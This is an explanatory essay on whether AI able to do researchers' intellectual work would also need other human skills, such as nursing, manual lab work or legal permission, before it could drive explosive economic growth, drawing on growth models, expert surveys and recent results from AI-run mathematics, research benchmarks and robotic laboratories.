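# Would AI that matches human researchers still need other human skills to raise economic growth?

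## The argument from human-level AI to very fast growth, and the premise in dispute

World output, the total value of goods and services produced in a year, has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether advanced AI could raise that rate tenfold, to 30% a year. At that pace, which forecasters call explosive growth, the world economy would double every two to three years. Many forecasts of explosive growth assume that once AI reaches human level, machines can take over every kind of work. But an AI could match human researchers and still be unable to do many other jobs, and economists and AI forecasters disagree about how much such an AI would speed up growth.

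Drug development is one example. In September 2026 the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase III trial, the last and largest stage of testing before a company applies for approval. The drug, rentosertib, was developed with generative AI and is intended to treat a lung-scarring disease with a median survival of two to four years after diagnosis. Respiratory Therapy reported that the trial calls for 320 patients at 47 centers across China to take the drug or a placebo every day for 52 weeks. Somebody has to recruit these patients, examine them, measure how fast their lungs decline and look after those who get worse. Laboratory work cannot replace studies of how a drug acts in the human body, according to *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research from the FDA, the US drug regulator. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered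 or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

A much better system, called "research-capable AI" here, could do all the intellectual work of a pharmaceutical researcher at human level or above. It could read the literature, pick the biological target, design the molecule and write the trial plan, but it might still be unable to run the trial, make the pills or nurse the patients. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares drug testing to one slow toll booth fed by seven lanes of traffic, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. The dispute about growth is over how much of the economy has a bottleneck like this.

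### Why labor is the input that matters

A growth model is one or more equations that calculate output from inputs. The usual inputs are capital (buildings and equipment), labor (people's work) and technology. Economists normally measure technology as total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output per unit of the other inputs combined. If two factories have identical machines and staff and one makes 10% more, its TFP is 10% higher.

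Economists call capital an accumulable input because an economy can save part of its output, spend it on machines, and use the machines to produce more output. If nothing else grows, this loop slows down, because each addition of capital raises output by less than the last. Economists call this "diminishing returns to capital". Davidson illustrates it with laptops. The first billion go to the workers who gain most from them, and the next billion help somewhat less. By the time ten billion exist, another billion makes little difference because there is nobody left to use them.

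*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the debate, uses a simple model in which 1% more capital raises output by 0.3% if labor and technology stay fixed. Doubling the number of machines in the economy would then raise output by only 23%. Doubling it again would cost twice as much and raise output by another 23%.

Doubling the workforce along with the machines would solve this, since one could then copy every factory, staff included, and double output. But investing more does not produce more workers. Higher output used to mean more food and therefore more people, but since about 1880, families in the richer countries have had fewer children as their incomes rose. Labor is now the one major input that does not grow when output does, which is why, in most standard models, accumulating machines cannot sustain growth.

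### The argument

The longer report behind Davidson's piece, which he wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy, lays out the case for explosive growth in detail. The core of Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, comes down to four premises:

1. People will build human-level AI.
2. Such AI can do every task that people do, at no more than the cost of a human worker. (Call this condition full substitution.)
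3. Labor therefore becomes accumulable, because an economy can spend its output on more AI workers.
4. With capital, labor and technology all accumulable, returns to these inputs are increasing, and growth accelerates.

Premise 4 depends on how ideas differ from machines. Any number of factories can use the same solar panel design, but each needs its own machines. Doubling the machines and workers is therefore enough to double output with the existing stock of ideas. If the extra workers also produce new ideas, output more than doubles. The extra output pays for more AI workers, and those that do research produce ideas that raise output further.

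The obvious worry is that ideas get harder to find. The models allow for this, and whether the loop speeds up or fades comes down to two numbers. Let *a* be the percentage by which output rises when all accumulable inputs rise by 1% and technology stays fixed. Let *r*, the returns to research, be the percentage gain in technology that a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually buys. If an economy raises everything it can accumulate by 1%, research effort included, output ends up about *a* + *r* percent higher. Growth accelerates if

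*a* + *r* > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu take *r* to be about 0.32, from an estimate for the US economy, so the returns to research diminish steeply. With people doing the work and only capital able to accumulate, *a* is 0.3, as in the earlier example. The sum is then 0.62, and each round of reinvestment achieves less than the one before. Under full substitution, *a* rises to 1 and the sum to 1.32. A fixed input such as land could lower *a*, but growth would still accelerate unless *a* fell to 0.68 or below.

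Full substitution might be enough for very fast growth even without new ideas. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology fixed and let the economy build AI workers alongside other machines. They estimate that one AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its output, an ordinary rate, would grow by 30% a year. The brain estimate is a guess that could be off by a large factor, and the calculation assumes software as efficient as the brain. Still, the result shows how much the argument depends on premise 2, because even a conservative model produces enormous growth once machines can replace any worker.

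### The parallel with population

Davidson also argues that growth has sped up in a similar way before. Ten thousand years ago, world output took roughly 3,000 years to double. Growth was about 0.3% a year in 1400 and about 3% by 1900. One explanation, which several growth economists have developed, is a feedback loop in which better farming techniques fed a larger population, which then came up with more new techniques, so each doubling came sooner than the last. The loop broke around 1880. New ideas still made people richer but no longer led to larger populations, and growth in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year per person. AI workers would play the role in the loop that additional people once did.

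One striking piece of evidence supports this. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE and found that their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their starting populations. But that is only five data points, and the figures for ancient output are very uncertain. Davidson also concedes that most papers on very long-run growth conclude that the industrial revolution raised growth once, with no feedback loop building up beforehand. The historical parallel makes the argument more plausible, but anyone who rejects the parallel still has to address modern growth models, which give much the same answer when they assume full substitution.

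Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, though he says that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds were about even. Experts in a survey of long-run growth that Davidson cites were far more doubtful. They expected growth of about 2% a year per person on average, and none of them gave even a 10% chance to average growth above 6%. But advanced AI was not mentioned in the survey, so it is hard to know whether they had rejected the argument or never considered it.

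### The premise in dispute

Davidson mostly stipulates premise 2. He asks the reader to imagine that Google announces "AI robots" that can do any task a human laborer can do, for less money, and he calls the scenario extreme. Within the scenario, premise 3 follows almost by definition. How likely the scenario is remains harder to judge, because the forecasts Davidson relies on do not all concern the same thing. One is a survey about machines that could do all human work, and another starts from the computation needed to match a human brain. Davidson notes that their definitions of human-level AI differ slightly. Even a slight difference could matter a great deal for this argument, since a machine might count as human-level on one definition and still leave premise 2 false.

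The objection accepts premise 1 and denies premise 2. An AI could match the best human scientists and still be unable to nurse, negotiate or repair a boiler. People would then have to keep doing those things, and investment cannot produce more people. As machines accumulated while the supply of human labor stayed fixed, each new machine would add little output, like an extra laptop that nobody is free to use.

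Davidson himself discusses a version of this under the name "automation limits". It comes from a 2017 model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which every task in production is essential, so if performance on one task stays fixed, total output has a ceiling however much the others improve. Davidson's example is a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and cheese very quickly but a person has to put them together, sandwiches can be made only as fast as that person works. He thinks this may also plausibly explain why a century of automation has not raised the growth rate. Farming was once a very large share of the economy, and its productivity has risen enormously. As food became plentiful, people valued additional food less and spent their money on other things, so further gains in farming now add little to total output.

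Davidson finds the objection partially convincing. He accepts that growth could not rise without limit if there were a fixed set of tasks that machines couldn't do, but he thinks a large temporary surge could come first. He also doubts that machines would never learn to do those tasks, or that the tasks would always be essential. The argument in his shorter piece requires only that AI replace workers "in most jobs", including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. That is a much weaker condition than AI doing every task, and the difference could be decisive in the sandwich model.

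Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's investigation, had argued in a series of essays that AI might dramatically accelerate science and technology this century. He later named full automation as the weakest point in his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he considers the possibility that AI could do only 99% of what scientific and technological progress requires. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but be unable to get permission from regulators. The last 1% could then hold up everything else, making near-full automation far less effective than full automation. Karnofsky also worries that survey respondents who forecast when machines will do "every task" may be picturing slightly less capable AI, which might have a much smaller effect.

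Davidson's sandwich concerns the whole economy, while Karnofsky's missing 1% is part of research itself. Karnofsky's version is more awkward because it suggests that even research might not speed up much when AI can do all of a researcher's thinking. Economists have recently taken up the same worry. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking AI's work as the last obstacle, so an essential 1% of human oversight limits growth even after machines do the other 99%. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough.

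Some delays in drug development are not caused by missing skills. Patients take rentosertib for 52 weeks because the researchers want to know what happens over that period, and even perfect robot nurses would not shorten it. Karnofsky mentions such waiting as an additional problem that would remain if AI could do everything people do. Davidson likewise treats slow experiments, regulation and the supply of raw materials separately from automation limits, and gives about a 25% chance that an obstacle of this sort prevents explosive growth. Someone could accept premise 2 and still expect these delays to matter.

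The argument might survive the objection about skills in three ways. First, whatever enables a machine to do first-rate science might also give it the other skills, such as managing a hospital ward. Premise 2 would then follow from premise 1. Second, growth might not need the missing skills. Premise 2 would then be false, but the argument would need only a weaker premise. Karnofsky makes this reply, suggesting that fully automating a fairly small set of activities might be enough. Third, AI research might create the missing skills. For example, an AI that cannot nurse might design a robot that can. Davidson relies on something like this when he says that an AI able to do any remote job would probably lead quickly to the robotics that explosive growth requires, though he does not give his reasons in the report.

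To rule out the forecast, the objection has to be right on all three points. Even if it is wrong on the last, it could still matter for a long time. If AI has to develop replacements for nurses, factory workers and electricians before growth takes off, the gap between human-level AI and explosive growth could be two years or forty.

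## What "human-level" AI can mean

Forecasters use "human-level AI" for at least five different things, and only the most demanding of them is premise 2. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. AI that scores as well as people on tests of reasoning.
2. AI that can do a researcher's intellectual work (research-capable AI).
3. AI that can do every cognitive task, roughly anything a person could do at a computer. This is a common definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI.
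4. AI that can do every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house.
5. AI that can do every task for no more than a human worker costs (full substitution).

An AI at one level can normally do what the earlier levels require, but it might take years to reach the next one.

### The definitions in use

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do 39 tasks, including winning the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. Putnam problems are fully stated and have known solutions, whereas a researcher has to find a problem worth solving, may spend years on it, and has no answer key. A high score on this sort of test is level 1, and it doesn't show whether the AI could do the rest of a mathematician's job.

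For level 2, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The term refers to research on AI itself, which happens mostly on computers. Such a system could replace an AI company's entire research staff and still be unable to examine a patient in the rentosertib trial.

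Karnofsky's essays on this century rely on a broader notion, PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines it as AI that could do essentially everything people have to do to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many, and he thinks it might be narrower than AGI. Taken literally, the definition includes any physical work that research requires. If new drugs need trials with nurses, for example, PASTA has to include robot nurses or some way of managing without nurses. But Karnofsky's examples are nearly all desk work, such as writing papers and designing experiments or manufacturing processes. Someone who goes by the examples will probably expect PASTA much sooner than someone who takes the definition literally.

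PASTA also doesn't fit neatly into the list. A system might be able to run every laboratory but be bad at selling insurance, or do any office job but be unable to handle lab equipment. Karnofsky's argument that PASTA could cause an explosion in science doesn't depend on machines being able to do the rest of the economy's work, but Premise 2 assumes that they can.

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to mix up. Lifland and colleagues also forecast "top-expert-dominating AI", which they describe in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work and in another as AI that is "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks". Only the second description covers an electrician's work. In a reply to their forecast, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes this AI as matching or beating top experts at virtually all *cognitive* tasks, which is probably what Lifland and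 colleagues mean. The word "virtually" also matters if Karnofsky is right that a missing 1% could hold up everything else.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which presents a 2019 survey, uses a definition close to level 4. It counts machines as human-level if they can collectively outperform the median person paid to do the work at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This is a lower bar than beating the top experts, and it may be more relevant to growth, since most workers are not top experts. But it allows almost a tenth of these tasks to stay with people, and it has no condition on cost, so a robot that repaired boilers for $1,000 an hour would count as doing the task.

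Grace and colleagues set a stricter standard, "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is the closest of these definitions to premise 2, because it covers physical work as well as cost. But they also told respondents to ignore any advantage that people have simply by being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Machines could therefore meet this standard while courts and hospitals kept them out of many jobs, or before anyone had built enough of them to affect the economy.

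### Four reasons a task stays with people

People may keep doing a task because a machine cannot do it, a machine costs too much, the law forbids using one, or customers want a person. Only the first reason is a missing skill, but all four affect growth in the same way, because they leave the task with people and investment cannot produce more people. The reasons differ in what would have to change before a machine could take over.

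A robot plumber that does excellent work at ten times a human plumber's price would have every skill the job requires. It could do the task by the 2019 survey's definition, but Premise 2 would still be false for plumbing. The problem would be less severe than if the robot could not do the work at all, because anyone willing to pay its price could get more plumbing than human plumbers can supply. The price difference would also probably shrink. If the robot's cost fell by 30% a year and wages stayed the same, it would take between six and seven years to match a human plumber's price. If other goods became abundant while plumbers stayed scarce, customers would bid up plumbers' wages, and the robot would become competitive sooner.

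An AI might reason as well as any human judge but be legally barred from deciding cases. Improving the AI or running more copies of it would not help. A legislature could lift the ban quickly or keep it indefinitely. Until then, a court that is short of human judges would have a backlog, just as it would if the AI could not do the work.

A job is a bundle of tasks, and the size of the backlog depends on how much of that work the law reserves for people. If the law reserves only the final ruling, an AI could read the filings, research the precedents and draft the judgment, and one human judge could get through far more cases. If the law requires a person to hear every witness, the gain would be much smaller.

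The robot nurse is harder to classify. Suppose it can draw blood, give out pills and lift patients as safely as a person can, but patients still don't want it. They may assume that a robot will give worse care, in which case a week on the ward might change their minds. But if they want human company, the robot can't provide it, and it is hard to say that it can do the whole job. The preference may also apply to only part of the job, since many patients who want a person at the bedside would not care who counts the pills. Whether preferences like this could hold back growth depends partly on how much people would spend on human service.

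If staff don't trust an AI manager, it isn't clear whether the AI lacks a skill. Getting people to carry out a plan is a large part of management, and nobody would call a human manager competent if the whole team ignored their instructions. One test is to imagine a team that deals with its manager only by email and doesn't know the manager is an AI. If the team works as well as it would under a human, the AI has the skill and the staff dislike being managed by a machine. If the team still fails, the AI is a bad manager. The AI could also be a bad manager whom staff would distrust anyway for being a machine, and the law might add a further obstacle by requiring a human to be responsible for safety on the site.

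The reply that AI research would soon supply whatever is missing is more plausible for some of these gaps than for others. Research could plausibly give a robot better hands and make it cheaper. It could also change people's minds indirectly, for example by showing that robot nurses make fewer mistakes. But it cannot repeal a law, and a patient who wants human company may still want it after reading the evidence.

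### What the expert surveys found

Experts give these notions substantially different dates, which indicates that they don't regard them all as roughly the same. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They received 1,714 forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task. They also asked 774 respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both questions came with the same instructions about juries and adoption.

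The researchers had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 results. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each event.

| Survey | Researchers surveyed | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
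| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get these dates, which are not medians, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Fitting and averaging the curves both require judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so the exact years deserve little weight. But a gap of about 70 years or more has appeared in all three rounds.

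Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, says that full automation differs because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's instructions exclude deployment. Some respondents may have considered it anyway, since it is hard to imagine the end of all human jobs without wondering whether people would allow it.

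The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and give a date for it too. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. Also, only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

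A small change in how Grace and colleagues asked a question could shift the answers a lot. They gave half the respondents a set of years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for years. The chance of machines doing every task reached 50% in 34 years when the years were fixed, but in 17 years when the probabilities were fixed.

The gap is therefore weak evidence about when machines will be able to do every job, and better evidence that "every task" does not make people think of every job. It fits Karnofsky's suspicion that respondents picture slightly less capable AI, but it would look the same if the questions about particular jobs had made respondents too pessimistic.

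The forecasts for individual occupations show more directly that experts distinguish research from other work. Respondents in the two later rounds expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers sooner than the 2016 respondents had, but surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople later. They also did not expect high-level machine intelligence to transform technology at once. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after it arrived, and an 80% chance after thirty years.

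The dates in the table are outdated, since the latest answers are from 2023 and AI has advanced very quickly since then. In July 2025 Grace told AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that results from a 2024 round should be out soon, but in early 2026 the review of AGI forecasts still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The dates also depend on who is asked. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of another group of forecasters, many of them fairly new to AI, expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

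Recent forecasts have much shorter timelines but still treat the levels separately. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no large deliberate slowdown in AI development. They gave only a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist by the end of 2027. Their largest source of evidence was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

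Tadepalli objects that this evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Automating all cognitive work might also depend on other things, such as collecting data in fields outside AI, and METR's estimate doesn't cover how long that would take. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but admits to not having thought about it enough to join the debate. The objection is limited but sound, and it applies even more strongly to physical work, which the white-collar forecast leaves out.

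Members of the public make a similar distinction. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Among staff at Anthropic, the AI company that ran the survey, the figures were 91% and a little over half. Many people evidently find it easier to imagine AI making a Nobel-level discovery than doing their job, although a single discovery is a lower bar than a whole research career, and people may underestimate how replaceable they are.

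### Which definition premise 2 needs

Premise 2 requires level 5, full substitution. Strictly, even full substitution is not quite enough for premise 3, that labor becomes accumulable. People must also permit machines to do the work and be willing to accept them, at least in every task essential to the economy. For example, if AI is not allowed to serve as a judge, building more AI does not increase the supply of judges.

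A forecast of high-level machine intelligence, as Grace and colleagues define it, therefore supports most of the argument. It covers skills and cost but not the law or people's preferences. AGI in the cognitive sense would leave plumbing, nursing and electrical work to people unless robotics had also caught up. Machines that do 90% of tasks might be enough or might fall far short, depending on which tasks remain.

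Research-capable AI supports premise 2 only if there is also reason to think that the other skills would come with it or soon after. Forecasters now expect research-capable AI within a year or so, at least for research on AI itself. But if "human-level" means level 2 in premise 1 and level 5 in premise 2, the second does not follow from the first, so those forecasts would not be enough to predict explosive growth even if they nearly settled premise 1.

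## What skills research itself requires

Forecasters disagree about how many human skills research needs. If it needs nearly all of them, an AI that can fully replace researchers can probably replace most other workers too, and premise 2 follows from premise 1. But AI could automate science and still leave much of the economy's work to people if research needs only a few of those skills. We can now check some of the forecasters' predictions against results from 2025 and 2026.

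### Two predictions about what goes first

In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, Karnofsky sees "a solid chance" that PASTA, his term for AI that could automate science and technology, will arrive before AI that makes low-skilled workers unemployable. If AI replaced every truck driver in the United States, over 3 million people would lose their jobs, but they would find other work. To keep them out of work for good, machines would have to outperform them at essentially everything anyone would pay them to do, including caring for people who want human company, intricate manual work, and interviewing neighbors to collect data. PASTA might not have to match people at certain kinds of movement and social interaction. Karnofsky suspects that those who expect AI to automate unskilled work first are assuming that the same things will be hard for AI as for people.

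Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the review of the growth debate discussed earlier, and Matthew Barnett expect something close to the reverse. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that a researcher's job takes much more than reasoning. An AI would have to operate ordinary computer programs, coordinate with a human team, keep a complicated project on course for a long time and handle physical equipment. By the time it could do all that well, they think, AI would already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs. (They also think that research and development, or R&D, contributes less to growth than people assume, which is a separate claim.)

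The two predictions could both be right, because Erdil and Barnett compare research with *a large share* of ordinary jobs, whereas Karnofsky compares it with *everything* a low-skilled worker could be paid for. For example, machines could take over call centers and warehouses first, then research, and only much later the care of patients who insist on a human nurse. The real disagreement is over whether science can do without human hands and social skills.

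### Counting a researcher's tasks

Erdil and Barnett support their view with a list of what medical scientists do, taken from O*NET, a US survey that breaks each occupation into tasks and scores their importance. For each of 14 tasks, they asked whether someone could do it with abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities, such as those used to write reports, code or prove theorems.

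Six of the 14 tasks were judged to pass, including writing journal articles and applying for grants. Preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes fail. Of the five most important tasks, only one passes, standardizing drug doses and the procedures for making medicines. The top-ranked task, following safety procedures when handling toxic materials, fails.

Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that also need complex computer use, and those that require someone to be physically present. They conclude that much of the work in these occupations, too, involves physical manipulation or acting independently on a computer.

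Erdil and Barnett's approach is a reasonable start, but they acknowledge that their labels are guesses, and some are debatable. They count advising physicians as abstract reasoning, even though they list coordination with other people among the extra abilities that research requires. They don't count planning and directing studies, though much of that happens at a desk. They also exclude a task if any part of it needs something besides reasoning. Only three of the eight excluded tasks are plainly manual: handling toxic materials, preparing samples and operating instruments. The others, such as investigating what causes a disease, combine thinking and laboratory work in unknown proportions.

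The count also ignores how long each task takes. Weighting the tasks by their importance scores lowers the share that passes only from 43% to 40%, but those scores don't measure time. Following safety rules may be vital and take up very little of the week, while writing and reading may fill half of it. For a junior scientist who spends all day at the bench, the count could be wrong in the other direction.

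A larger problem is that researchers can delegate. The head of a medical laboratory may rarely touch a pipette, because technicians and students do the bench work. An AI could also run the lab by sending instructions and getting data back, so the list overstates the skills it would need. But somebody still has to do the bench work. If an AI replaced the lead scientist in a lab with nine technicians, the lab would still need all nine. If the AI then came up with ten times as many experiments worth running, the lab would need ninety technicians to run them.

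Much of the dispute comes from confusing research tasks, research jobs and research fields. AI automates a *task* when it does one piece of the work, such as designing an experiment. It automates a *job* when it does everything an employer needs from one researcher, including deciding what to work on, even if it delegates some of the work. It automates a *field* when the field can keep producing results with no people in it, not even to prepare samples or repair equipment. PASTA, taken literally, means automating fields. Erdil and Barnett write about jobs, but they count bench work as part of the job, although an AI could leave it to technicians.

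### Mathematics

If research is mostly reasoning, AI should do best in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can give infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*, and a computer has checked it.

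Two months later, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot succeed with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through and understood the proof. The proof checker Lean has also certified it.

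These results count against part of Erdil and Barnett's case. Erdil and Barnett list long-term coherence among the abilities that researchers need beyond reasoning. Both AI systems were coherent enough to work for days on problems that specialists had failed to solve for years.

But a mathematician's job also includes finding good problems, and people had posed both of these long before. The origin of the method for Navier–Stokes is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force and which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). They relied heavily on AI, but two mathematicians were still involved. The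 proofs show that AI can do the hardest task in the job, but they are much weaker evidence that it can do the whole job.

Besides needing no equipment, mathematics has the advantage that a computer can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost (Zitnik, 2026, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*). An AI can therefore produce huge numbers of candidates and keep the few that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question, so an AI that reasoned just as well about biology would still learn from its mistakes much more slowly.

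### AI research

AI research falls between mathematics and biology. Its experiments run on computers, but they take hours or days and use expensive chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose and interpret such experiments, part of what researchers call "taste". Its eight open-ended tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts.

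The model being tested described each experiment to a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote and ran all the experiment code and reported the results. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same coding agent with the same limit of 40 hours of computing on a single chip. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

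The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline. Being twice as efficient would mean reaching the same score in half the time. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is slightly above the best human attempts. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

Researchers normally have to get experiments to work as well as think of them, so the coding agent could have masked a weakness. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 play both roles. It scored 0.80 times the human baseline when working alone and 0.84 times when the work was divided, a difference well within the noise. At least on tasks of this size, one model can design, run and interpret experiments about as well as two can. Models are also getting better at staying with a problem. The older GPT-5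 improved its chosen solution after the first 30 hours of computing in only 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, whereas the best human experts measured how much their results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The tasks came with a clear score to aim at, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models roughly halved. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and people might have done worse too, since no expert tried the harder version.

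Originality is harder to assess. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component missing from the existing literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so this doesn't show that AI is less original than they are. Forty hours of computing may be too little for anyone to invent something.

TasteVal does not test the choice of problem, because every task comes with one. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing this, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The AI has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for other human researchers. On this evidence, people are still better judges of which projects are worth doing, though they disagree with one another quite often.

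### Laboratory science

The clearest test of whether research needs people to do manual work is in biology and chemistry, where several groups have connected AI to robotic laboratories. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic lab run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make proteins more cheaply without growing living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, robots mixed them and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and nearly 30,000 mixtures, the cost of the test protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record.

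Smith and colleagues describe the human part as largely preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their own account shows that staff did more than this. When early measurements varied too much, staff reformulated some of the chemical stocks and tested them by hand. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, improved the cell extract, and switched to a different DNA template just before the fourth round, when results jumped. In that round, GPT-5 also gained access to the internet and to a paper by the previous record holders, so nobody can say how much of the jump was due to the AI. Technicians caught a GPT-5 design that called for a negative volume of water, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the practical side of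 laboratory work still needs experienced operators.

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first described AutoDNA, a system that needs less help. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and AutoDNA's AI agents search the literature, choose chemicals, write the code that controls the instruments and revise the plan based on the results. The system first tests the code in a simulation, which in one case caught an attempt to measure a sample before its container was in the machine.

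In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored a digital message in 78 strands of DNA and read it back correctly. The run took 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, about one a minute. People mostly cleared away waste and refilled supplies when the system asked, according to the Chinese outlet NetEase Tech (2026). But much of the human work came before the run. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people built and configured the lab, prepared the chemicals, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments also involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals.

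Other laboratories divide the work in a similar way. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that when a rack jams at night, the system alerts a sleeping graduate student, who logs in and tries to fix it through the lab's cameras. People also choose the direction of the research. Speed did not guarantee good science, since *Nature* corrected a 2023 paper on the lab's "new" materials after outside researchers questioned whether they were new.

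Google's system can catch some errors of this kind by itself. In one experiment, it seemed to have found a better molecule for detecting the protein myoglobin. It then added a control, which showed that the molecule did not recognize the target, and changed its design rules. But Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review its designs, check its plans and supervise the robots, as Zhang (2026) reported in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

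Most of these experiments are also easier to automate than laboratory science in general. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that self-driving laboratories typically search a set of possible experiments for the best result, as GPT-5 did with its mixtures. A few go further, such as one at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that forms its own hypotheses about yeast and tests them with little human help, according to *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). But none of these experiments involves looking after sick patients, as rentosertib's clinical trial did.

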